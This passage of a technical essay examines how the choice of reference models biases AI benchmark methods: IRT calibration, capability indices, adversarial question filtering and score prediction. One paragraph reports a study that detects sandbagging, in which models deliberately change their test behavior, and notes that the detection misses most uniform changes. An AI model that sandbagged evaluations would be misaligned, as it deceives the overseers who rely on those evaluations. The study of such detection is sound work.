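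This shows that the choice of models within this population adds little noise to the estimates. It provides almost no evidence about a different population, because a random split gives both halves the same mixture of developers, sizes and training methods. In the example above, randomly splitting a large mixed pool would produce nearly the same difficulties in each half, even though invariance fails completely between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

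Redundancy among the models also raises the correlation. Paquin and Jain report that their 1,000 models include 869 distinct ones and only 50 combinations of base family and size, an average of 20 models per combination. Most models in one half therefore have close relatives in the other. If relatives gave identical answers, the pool would be as informative as 50 models. For an item that half the models pass, the standard error of the pass rate would then be 7.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 independent models. Relatives' answers actually differ somewhat, so the real standard error is between these two values. Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for item parameters, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe this leaderboard. It matters more if the aim is to measure new models, because families with many derivatives have the most influence on the difficulty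 estimates. Llama models made up 319 of the 1,000.

The audit's appendix contains a better test of invariance. Paquin and Jain recalibrated the difficulties separately on 99 early models, from families such as Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2, and on 606 more recent ones, including Llama 3, Qwen2 and Mixtral. The correlation between the two sets of difficulties fell to 0.832. Noise alone would have limited it to 0.967, so the drop is mostly real. After correction for noise, the correlation is about 0.86, which means roughly a quarter of the variation in difficulty for one generation is not shared with the other. These generations are only a year or two apart, and the named families all date from before reasoning models became common.

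Paquin and Jain also tested for DIF between families. They sorted models into ten levels of ability and, at each level, compared how often Llama models and models from another family passed each item. They flagged 43% of items for Mixtral, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. Some of these flags may reflect the response patterns of a few base models with many derivatives. Because the comparison matches models on overall ability, items that favor one family must roughly balance items that favor the other. DIF may therefore hardly change scores on the whole test, but it could considerably change scores on a small selection of items, as in a shortened test.

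MMLU comes fairly close to measuring a single ability in this pool of models. When Paquin and Jain gave each model one ability for science and mathematics and another for everything else, the two correlated at 0.965, and 83.5% of the models had nearly equal values for both. The clearest exceptions were models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which did much better on science and mathematics. A calibration that fits most of its pool well can therefore have its worst fit for a kind of model that is about to become common.

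### Small pools

Many calibrations use far fewer than 1,000 models, which can make discrimination estimates especially unreliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models in half, calibrated each half separately, and selected the 25 most discriminating items from the first calibration. In the second calibration, these items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench.

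Part of the loss comes from selection, because the highest estimates tend to be those with the largest upward errors. The rest comes from fitting the curve to a small table of answers. If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Similarly, if every model passes an item, its estimated difficulty falls towards minus infinity. Both situations are more likely with few models.

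Fonseca Rivera and colleagues addressed this by adding priors, assumptions about plausible values that pull extreme estimates towards the middle. With priors, the top items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. The halves were again random, so the improvement shows that priors reduce noise, but not whether the same items would distinguish between models of a different kind. The researchers also removed items on which all the models agreed, since these could not distinguish between models in this pool. A future model might respond differently to those items, and a test without them would miss the difference.

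Their study uses the calibration to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately changes its behavior on a test. In the experiment, the models were told that they were under evaluation and should be extremely cautious. A person-fit statistic measures how probable a model's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. The audit flags a model if its value on this statistic falls below the 10th percentile of 171 models in the pool. The audit caught 90% of the runs in which models changed their behavior only in their weakest harm category, and 97% of those in which they changed it only after a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those in which they changed it on every item.

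That cutoff is a norm-referenced score, like the percentiles discussed earlier. It is set to give false alarms on 10% of the pool, but the rate may differ for models unlike those in the pool. Under this statistic, a model looks suspicious if it fails easy items while passing difficult ones. In the example, where difficulty was calibrated on non-reasoning models, an honest reasoning model shows this pattern because it passes the "hard" calculation items more often than the "easy" recall items. An auditor could therefore wrongly conclude that a new type of model is dishonest.

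Zhou and colleagues used 12 models to calibrate 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, with a neural network that estimates four parameters per item. Twelve models can produce only 4,096 patterns of right and wrong answers, so about ten items share each pattern on average, and the answers can't distinguish between items with the same pattern. The models were also clustered in ability, with eight strong models and four that Zhou and colleagues added because they were weaker. As evidence of stability, the paper reports that difficulties estimated from random subsets of the items correlated at between 0.74 and 0.95 with those from the full set. All of these estimates used the same 12 models, so they cannot show what difficulties a different 12 would have produced.

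Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) systematically examined small and clustered pools in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item parameters and ability distributions from six well-known benchmarks, generated artificial answer tables under three IRT models, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered the values used to generate the tables. One of the four was a neural method of the type Zhou and colleagues used. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, while the faster methods could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when the pool was small or its abilities did not follow a bell curve. Invariance held in every simulation because the artificial answers came from IRT models. Real pools can have DIF in addition to these errors.

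Collecting more information from each model can partly make up for a small pool of models. Where it is available, Takayama and Shimizu use the probability that a model assigns to the correct option instead of scoring its answer right or wrong. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding the same number of models with right-or-wrong answers. But they note that asking one model the same question repeatedly does not add test-takers, and that related models violate the independence assumption behind their standard errors.

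### Indices that merge many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and

expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Researchers estimate difficulty from models' answers so that they can compare models that were never given the same test. If an old and a new model have no benchmark in common, other models that were tested on some of each one's benchmarks can connect them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Because the models were tested on different benchmarks, their ranking depends on the estimated difficulties, which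 depend on the other models in the data.

Like any IRT scale, the index has an arbitrary zero and unit. Ho and colleagues set both with WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense reasoning. The current version instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Suppose the estimates before this conversion are 0 for Sonnet, 2 for GPT-5 and 3 for a third model. The third model's published score is then 160. If new benchmark results lower GPT-5's estimate to 1.8, the third model's score rises to 163.3, although its own estimate is still 3. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that scores may shift slightly "even for models whose data have not changed", and advises readers to compare models and ignore the absolute values.

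A shift of this kind preserves the order, but a more serious risk is that benchmarks, like items, can be easier for one model family than for another at equal overall capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the software advantage in most generations of Claude, while the gap in mathematics had shrunk to within one point for two recent models. A pool with more Claude models would therefore make software benchmarks look easier, and doing well on them would raise a new model's estimated capability less. Epoch AI says that the index reflects how difficult tasks are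 on average for AI models, not for people.

Difficulty is also hard to estimate for new benchmarks, because few models do well on them. Most of the scores are near zero, where the curve is almost flat, so they give little information about how far away the 50% point is. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. The first model to do well on one could therefore get too high a capability estimate until more models' scores bring it down. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, much as adding a copy of a weak opponent doubled that opponent's weight in a mean win rate.

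Ho and colleagues tested one change to the pool of models by varying their rule that excludes models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and it made little difference. This is reassuring about sparsely tested models, but removing a whole family or generation of models would be a larger change.

From the historical data, Ho and colleagues estimated that progress at the frontier sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 index units per year around April 2024. The ratio of these two rates does not depend on the index's zero or unit, but it does depend on the estimated difficulty of recent benchmarks relative to older ones. Overestimating the difficulty of the newest benchmarks would tend to exaggerate recent progress.

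Anthropic (2026) used its own version of the index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A day after the card's date, it revised the section's wording to distinguish this version from the public leaderboard. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the card, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It shares so few results with the public data that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. The estimated speed-up in progress ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on which earlier model was chosen as the start of the faster period.

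## Test questions chosen because reference models fail them

Many benchmark builders remove questions that existing models can already answer, because tests become less useful as models improve. Phan, Gatti and colleagues noted in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU by early 2025, which leaves little room to tell them apart. In adversarial filtering, a builder keeps only the questions that one or more reference models, called adversaries, get wrong. The builder can filter existing questions or ask people to write new ones until the adversary fails.

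### Filtering an existing set

The simplest filter runs the adversary on every question and discards those it gets right. *WinoGrande* (2019), which presented a test of common-sense reasoning, introduced a more elaborate filter called AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering) to remove questions that a model can answer by a shortcut.

SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, shows why someone might choose test questions that reference models fail. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained the language model RoBERTa on the second sentences alone. It still chose the right label 72% of the time, because the people who wrote those sentences had left clues to the label in their choice of words.

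AFLite works as follows:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the dataset and then discard that part. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 questions for this.
2. Use the trained adversary to turn each remaining question into an embedding.
3. Split the remaining questions at random. Train a simple classifier to predict the answers from the embeddings in one part, and test it on the other part. Repeat this with many random splits.
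4. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions it received when it was outside the training part.
5. Remove the questions with the highest scores, as long as they exceed a threshold such as 75%. Go back to step 3, and stop when too few questions exceed the threshold or the set has reached its target size.

The adversary here affects which questions are kept by supplying their embeddings, not by answering them. A question stays in the test if simple classifiers can't predict its answer from those embeddings, though they might predict it easily from another model's.

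Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three adversaries in turn: the older system ESIM, the language model BERT, and BERT's stronger successor RoBERTa. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Tested | No filter | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

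RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points without a filter, by 9.6 points when the filter uses BERT as the adversary, and by 5.6 points when it uses RoBERTa. The comparison with people changes even more, with RoBERTa going from 4.5 points above human performance without a filter to 15.2 points below it on the set filtered with RoBERTa's own embeddings. Some of the models' losses come from having less training data, because Le Bras and colleagues retrained them on the much smaller filtered set. Training RoBERTa on a random subset of about the same size lowered its score by 4.3 points.

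There is good evidence that AFLite removes real shortcuts. RoBERTa trained on filtered data did better on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to make models fail if they rely on overlapping words. Its accuracy on one type of pair rose from 28.2% to 46.3%, although it did slightly worse on a few other tests. These results support using AFLite to clean training data, but they don't show whether it produces a fair test for comparing models.

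### Writing questions until a model fails

In the other procedure, a person writes a new question with its correct answer, and the adversary attempts it at once. If the adversary answers correctly, the writer revises the question or starts another. If it answers incorrectly, the question moves to the next stage, often a check by other people. The organizers reward writers for questions the adversary gets wrong. They may then retrain the adversary on what the writers have produced and begin a harder round.

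*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how ANLI, which uses the same task as SNLI, was built in three rounds. People wrote questions to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the other two. A writer who finds a weakness can keep writing questions that probe it, while a filter can only select from a fixed set. But probing this way can also tie the questions more closely to one model's weaknesses.

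### Resemblance and luck

Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and a builder keeps the 300 that A missed. A scores 0 on the new test. B's score depends on how many of its own errors are among those 300:

B's score = 1 − (errors that A and B share) / (A's errors)

If B's errors are independent of A's, B misses 30% of the 300 questions and scores 70%, so the test is no harder for B than before. If B shares 80% of its errors with A, it misses 240 of the 300 questions and scores 20%. B's accuracy on the original questions is the same in both cases. Between models of equal ability, the filtered score measures only how much each model's errors overlap with A's.

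Resemblance to A can also outweigh a difference in ability. For example, a third model, C, might answer 80% of the original questions correctly and share 180 of its 200 errors with A. C would then score 40% on the filtered test, 30 points below the independent version of B, even though C beats that version by 10 points on the full set.

A's zero is partly bad luck, because language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Suppose A always solves 600 of the 1,000 questions, never solves 200, and solves each of the remaining 200 half the time. In a typical run it gets about 700 right. The 300 it misses are the 200 it never solves and about 100 of the uncertain ones. On a second run of those 300 questions, A would get about 50 right, a score of 17%.

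A's score rises even though A has not improved, because the builder selected 100 questions that A had failed by chance, and A does not fail all of them again. If the second run came from a new version of A with the same ability, the rise from 0 to 17% would look like progress. Requiring four failures in a row reduces the problem. Only one in 16 of the uncertain questions, about 13 in all, would then be selected, and A would score about 3% on a fresh run.

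### Eighteen adversaries compared

Le Bras and colleagues compared three adversaries on one dataset. Phang and colleagues compared 18 language models as adversaries on four datasets. They filtered each dataset with each model and then evaluated all 18 models on every filtered set. The datasets were SNLI, the similar MNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Phang and colleagues modified AFLite so that the classifiers were never trained on the test questions. They also trained the evaluated models on unfiltered data, which avoids the complication in the earlier SNLI results.

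Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also depended on the adversary. The strongest adversaries badly distorted the ranking on MNLI and SNLI, but the better models still tended to rank higher on the two common-sense datasets.

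Models did especially badly on tests filtered with their own base model. None rose in the ranking, and nearly all fell several places, except the weakest, which could not fall any further. The adversary and the evaluated model were trained separately from the same base model, so the effect came from that shared origin. A developer could therefore cause it without ever running the released model on the questions.

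Phang and colleagues suggest that the rankings may also be unstable because harder sets are noisier. A strong adversary leaves a larger share of questions that are too hard for every model. The models then do little better than guessing, and their order depends on small differences in luck. On MNLI and SNLI, the scores ended up between about 35% and 45%. With eighteen models spread over ten points, neighboring scores are on average 0.6 points apart. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score at that level would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so neighboring models would often change places even if the filter affected them all equally.

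Noise plausibly explains much of the reshuffling, but not why models fell in the ranking on tests built from their own base model. If filtering only randomized the ranking, models from the lower half would tend to move up, and none did.

The questions that people wrote show the same pattern. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa, the model that question writers worked against in those rounds, scored markedly below chance. If the questions had merely been too hard for RoBERTa, it would have scored at about chance too. This evidence is more limited, because only two of the 18 models had been used this way.

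### Disputed and wrong answers

Filtering also leaves a test with more questions that people disagree about. Five people had labeled each item in MNLI and SNLI. Their average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI test, but it fell almost steadily as the adversaries became stronger, reaching 73.2% on the questions left by the strongest one. Agreement was about 91% on the questions that AFLite removed in its first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They suggest that such questions could still be useful if models had to predict the full distribution of human answers instead of one official label.

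Mislabeled questions are a particular problem because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps them. A better adversary therefore produces a test with a larger share of mislabeled questions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and the adversary solves 90% of the other 980. It fails 98 of those and, if it never happens to give the wrong official answer, all 20 mislabeled ones. Mislabeled questions then make up 17% of the filtered test, compared with 2% of the original. If the adversary instead solves 98% of the other 980, mislabeled questions make up about half of the filtered test.

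A filter of this kind can select flawed questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, twelve models all missed the same 107 questions. The study reproduces three of them. One refers to a figure missing from the dataset, another has two answer options cut short, and the third has an official answer corrupted by a typo. In each case, the models agreed on an answer other than the official one. The study recommends that clinicians review the questions but does not call them confirmed errors.

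### OpenTWBench: one pool of seven models

Phang and colleagues suggested using several adversary models, which reduces the influence of each. The builder then has to decide whether to keep every question that at least one model fails or only those that all of them fail.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the first rule in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. They ran seven open-weight models on 2,665 four-option questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one model got wrong. The seven models, a pool frozen on August 24, 2026, scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the remaining questions.

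To test whether this selection was unfair to the models in the pool, Huang and colleagues repeated it with one model left out. They used the other six to choose the questions, then tested the left-out model on them. The paper gives results for six of the seven models. The first three columns of the table show the paper's scores, in percent. The other two are derived by comparing each model's results when held out with its results when in the pool.

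| Model | All 2,665 questions | Held out | In the pool | Questions only it missed | Cost of membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 17 | 0.8 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9 | 61.3 | 59.0 | 63 | 2.3 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9 | 56.1 | 54.3 | 53 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 97 | 3.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 74 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2 | 52.9 | 46.9 | 191 | 6.0 |

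Llama-3.3-70B's score dropped the most when the model was included in the reference pool. With only the other six models in the pool, the test had 1,505 questions, and Llama answered about 796 of them correctly. Adding Llama brought in 191 more questions that only Llama had missed. This raised the total to 1,696 without adding any right answers for Llama, so its score fell by 6 points. Mistral-Large was the only model to miss 17 questions, and its score fell by 0.8 points.

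For 495 questions, or 29% of the benchmark, only one of the six models answered incorrectly, so a single unlucky answer was enough to put any of these questions in the test.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the selection preserves the ranking of the models. For the seven models in the pool, this was guaranteed, because the filter removed only the 969 questions that all seven had answered correctly. Each model lost the same number of right answers, so their order stayed the same. Because the total fell from 2,665 questions to 1,696, every gap in accuracy between them grew by a factor of 2,665/1,696, or about 1.57.

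The held-out scores are a good test of whether the selection distorted the ranking. The paper reports that their order matches the full set everywhere, but its figures show one exception. Nemotron leads Gemma-3 by 0.8 points on the full set and trails it by 0.2 points when each is held out. A difference that small could easily be chance, and the rest of the order is the same, so the selection did little to distort the ranking of these models. However, the experiment doesn't fully remove the influence of related models, because the pool included both Gemma models and two Llama models, and holding one out left a related model in the pool.

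Qwen3.8-27B, which took no part in the selection, scored 72.0% on the full set, 1.9 points behind gemma-4-31B. On the filtered set, both scored 59.0%. Huang and colleagues take the tie as a sign that the ranking survived, but gemma's lead would have grown to 3 points if the filter had treated the two models alike. Judging by its scores, Qwen missed about 50 of the 969 removed questions. The filter took those errors out of the test but kept every question that only gemma missed. A model outside the pool therefore has an advantage over a member of it, in this case about 3 points.

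The range of scores soon became outdated. By October 14, seven weeks after the freeze, the public leaderboard had 108 models, and only 29 scored within the original range of 46.9% to 74.6%. Another 22 scored above it, and the best reached 91.6%. Huang and colleagues distinguish between how long a stated range stays true and how long a test can separate models. The benchmark could still separate models after its range was outdated, since the 108 scores spanned 91 points, though part of that spread came from models that did not write their answers in the required format.

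Seven weeks is also an uncertain measure of how fast models improved, because some of the systems above the range may already have been strong enough to exceed it on the day of the freeze. The pool contained only open-weight models from one provider's catalog, and Google's Gemini models took the top three places on the leaderboard.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam applies a much stricter rule to questions that experts write. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Each question first went to several leading models. It advanced to human review only if the models could not solve it or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool. More than 70,000 attempts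 yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and 2,500 of these became the public test after expert review.

The first scores were very low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for o1 and 8.5% for DeepSeek R1. The paper takes them as evidence of a marked gap between AI models and human experts. They are weak evidence, because strictly filtering out questions that certain models can answer produces scores near zero for those models and similar ones, however able they are. Fewer than one in five attempts passed the filter, so the models could handle most of what the experts submitted, although some attempts may have been revisions of the same question.

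The paper acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design". It says they were above zero because of randomness in the models' answers, as in the example where A recovers on a second run. It also warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Later models did far better. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported 48.4% for Gemini 3. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Recovery from bad luck could explain only a small part of the rise. Most of it probably reflects greater ability, though it may have helped that the questions have been public since early 2025. Because the filter made the starting scores artificially low, the rise from 8% to 74% exaggerates how much the models improved on expert questions in general.

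Audits of the physics questions suggest that the benchmark also collected many defective items. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) covered 202 text-only questions. Its audit run ended with 98 rejected questions, of which the paper attributed 86 to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a lower rate, with incorrect or physically impossible official answers for 16 of 99 questions that required several steps of physical reasoning.

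The 43% and 16% figures come from different selections of questions and different definitions of an error. Neither audit examined the questions that the models had solved before submission, so neither can show how much of the problem the filter caused. Research-level questions are hard to write correctly even without a filter. But even the lower figure is large enough to affect comparisons between models near the top of the scale.

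### Humanity's First Exam

A test built from questions that models have failed can still be easy for models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built one from tasks that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They wrote original questions and tried each four times on five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI). A question qualified if any model got it wrong at least once. The benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, each group built from one original question. The best five of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

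The two facts are compatible because the rule is so lenient. Five models with four tries each make 20 attempts. If every model has a 95% chance of answering a certain question correctly, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Such a question would probably qualify even though each model nearly always answers it correctly. If the rule required all five models to fail on one try each, the question's chance of qualifying would be about one in three million. The panel also included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model whose errors alone could qualify a question that the larger models never missed.

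Kelly and colleagues want to measure the occasional errors that are a nuisance in Humanity's Last Exam. When models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants, the average for the best five fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark.

The panel still determines which weaknesses the test can reveal. The original questions could not capture a kind of mistake that none of the five models made in May or June 2026. If another developer's model is prone to such a mistake, it could look more reliable than it is, just as Qwen benefited when its own errors dropped out of the Taiwanese test.

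## Predicting a new model's score from earlier models

Running a full benchmark can take a lot of computing time. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, cite a language model that needed 4,200 GPU hours to complete HELM. Developers also often want to repeat their tests throughout training. Benchmark compression reduces the computing time by giving a new model only a small part of the test. A predictor then estimates the model's full score using answers from a reference pool of earlier models.

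### Building a short test

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, describe the usual procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. Run the pool on the full benchmark and record which items each model gets right.
2. Use these records to choose a small set of items, often a few dozen.
3. Fit a predictor that turns results on the chosen items into an estimate of the full score.
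4. Run the new model on the chosen items only, and apply the predictor.

Methods differ mainly in the second and third steps. Anchor Points, a widely used method, groups items that the same pool models got right, picks one item from each group, and weights it by the size of the group. Other methods use IRT to estimate the new model's ability from the chosen items and then its chance of passing each of the others. A simpler method chooses the items at random and fits a regression,

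estimated full score = w₀ + Σ wⱼ xⱼ, summed over the chosen items

where xⱼ is 1 if the model got item j right and 0 if it did not. The fitting procedure looks for weights that bring the estimates close to the pool models' known full scores. An item gets a large weight if the pool models that passed it also tended to do well overall.

A small pool makes it hard to choose good items, because many items have the same pattern of right and wrong answers across the pool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, with ten pool models and 20 chosen items. The Anchor Points estimate of the full score was off by 13.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the results on 20 random items. Their own method, RepCore, which also uses the pool models' internal activations, was off by 4.7. They drew the pool and target models at random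 from the same set, so the experiment doesn't show how well RepCore works when the target is stronger than its pool.

### What the predictor assumes about new models

These predictors assume that a new model's results on the chosen items relate to its full score in the same way as for the models in the pool. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and every model in the pool failed 200 of them. Anchor Points cannot distinguish these 200 items, so it may represent them all with a single item. A new model that solves half of them then gets credit for either all 200 or none, which makes its predicted score 10 percentage points too high or too low.

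The regression fails differently. If the sample includes some of the 200 hard items, the new model gets the same estimate whether it solves all of them or none. This happens because xⱼ is 0 on those items for every pool model, so the data contain no information about their weights. Ridge regression, the kind used here, penalizes large weights, and the penalty sets these to exactly zero.

### When the new model is stronger than the pool

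Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 methods for predicting a target model's score on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In the main experiments, each method used the target's results on at most 50 items. In the first test, a random three quarters of the models formed the pool and the rest were targets. In the second, the weakest half formed the pool and the top 30% were targets. The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points, including a repeat of the second test with 200 items.

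| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| IRT combined with Anchor Points | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

For targets similar to the pool, the regression on a random sample was one of the best methods. It did almost as well as searching 10,000 random samples for the best one, and that search had an error of 2.7 points. Choosing the items carefully therefore added little, and most of the gain came from the regression.

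For stronger targets, the same regression had about three times the error of a plain average. Increasing the number of items from 50 to 200 reduced the regression's error only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, because the relationship it relied on no longer held. The same increase more than halved the plain average's error, which was mostly sampling noise. The IRT method lost much less accuracy, probably because its formula requires a stronger model to do better on every item, including those that few pool models passed.

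Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also conclude that a plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, even for similar targets. Their average results support this for stronger targets but not for similar ones. With stronger targets, the plain average had an error of 3.1 points on 100 items, and no method did better than 4.0 on 50. With similar targets, the plain average had an error of 3.3 points on 100 items, while the regression had an error of 2.9 on 50.

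A target model's similarity to the pool mattered as well as its strength. The researchers measured how closely each target's pattern of right and wrong answers resembled that of the earlier models in the pool, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. (Two unrelated models that each get 70% right will agree on 58% of items.) With almost every method except the plain average, prediction errors tended to be larger for less similar targets.

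### Correcting the prediction with the new model's own answers

One method in the comparison did better than a plain average in both tests. It predicts the new model's result on every item, checks the predictions on a random sample, and adds the average error it finds there:

estimate = mean prediction over all items + mean of (result − prediction) over the sampled items

Suppose the mean prediction is 0.60 over all items and 0.58 over the sampled ones, but the new model scores 0.75 on the sampled items. The predictions were 0.17 too low on the sample, so the estimated score over all items is 0.60 + 0.17 = 0.77.

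Starting from the sample score of 0.75 gives the same result. The predictions suggest that the sampled items are harder than the whole test by 0.02, so the method adds 0.02 and gets 0.77. If a different pool lowered every prediction by 0.10, the estimate would still be 0.77. The pool can distort the estimate only by changing the predicted difference in difficulty between the sample and the whole test.

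Zhang, Dorner and Hardt call their version augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) and write it in another form. With N items in the benchmark and n in the sample, it is

estimate = sample score + ((N − n) / N) × (mean prediction over unsampled items − mean prediction over sampled items)

If the example has 1,000 items and a sample of 50, the mean prediction over the other 950 is 0.601, which is 0.021 above 0.58. Since 95% of that difference is 0.02, the estimate is again 0.77, as expected because the two forms are algebraically identical.

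In their version, a separate regression for each target predicts the target's result on an item from the pool models' results on the same item. The regression learns its weights from the sampled items. If it has a free constant term, its errors on those items average exactly zero, so the predictions already contain the correction. A gap as large as 0.17 would arise with a predictor that had learned only from earlier models.

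The correction works because the average error of a predictor fixed in advance, measured on a random sample, is an unbiased estimate of its average error on the whole test, however bad the predictor is. This isn't true of a sample of items chosen for being informative. A bad predictor makes the corrected estimate less precise. If predictions and results have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate's typical error can be at most about 13% smaller than that of a plain average, and if they are unrelated, it is no smaller.

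The measured gains were also modest. With 50 items, AIPW's error was 30% lower than the plain average's for similar targets. For stronger targets, it was 13% lower with 50 items (and lower on 18 of the 19 benchmarks) but only 2% lower with 200 items.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, May 2026) reports a similar comparison, using pools of 30 models and a tenth of the items from each of seven benchmarks. The paper's own method selects items that are informative about the full score but overlap little with each other, then fits a regression that also takes pairs of items into account. For the stronger targets, they drew the pool from the weakest half of the models and tested on the top 30%. Errors in the table are root-mean-square errors in percentage points, and Kendall's correlation compares the predicted ranking of the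 targets with the true one.

| Method | Error, similar targets | Error, stronger targets | Kendall, similar targets | Kendall, stronger targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected items with regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| IRT combined with Anchor Points | 2.4 | 4.3 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Plain average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

AIPW had the lowest error for stronger targets, though its lead over the plain average was within the margin of uncertainty. Every other method that relied on the pool did worse than the plain average. For similar targets, AIPW had a much higher error than the selected items, so using it trades some accuracy on ordinary models for protection against unusual ones.

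The regression's errors also changed the ranking. A Kendall correlation of 0.51 means that about a quarter of the pairs of targets were in the wrong order, compared with 8% when the targets resembled the pool. The errors therefore varied among the stronger models. Drawing the pool from the weakest 70%, which leaves no gap in performance between pool and targets, reduced the error only to 8.6 points.

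Predicting scores for a new model family was much less of a problem. When Bowyer and colleagues removed one family from the pool and used it as the target, their method's error rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points. But the families were all open models on the same leaderboard, so this is little evidence of how well the method would work for a model built in a new way. Bowyer and colleagues also used data that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had prepared, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be with separate data.

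### Predicting whole benchmarks

Developers can apply the same idea to entire benchmarks by running the new model on a few of them and predicting its scores on the rest. *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020) tested this with language systems of its time and found that each additional result from the new system improved the predictions. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) tried to predict how the largest versions of two model families would score on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Predictions made without any of the target model's results were poor, but using a tenth of those results improved them a great deal.

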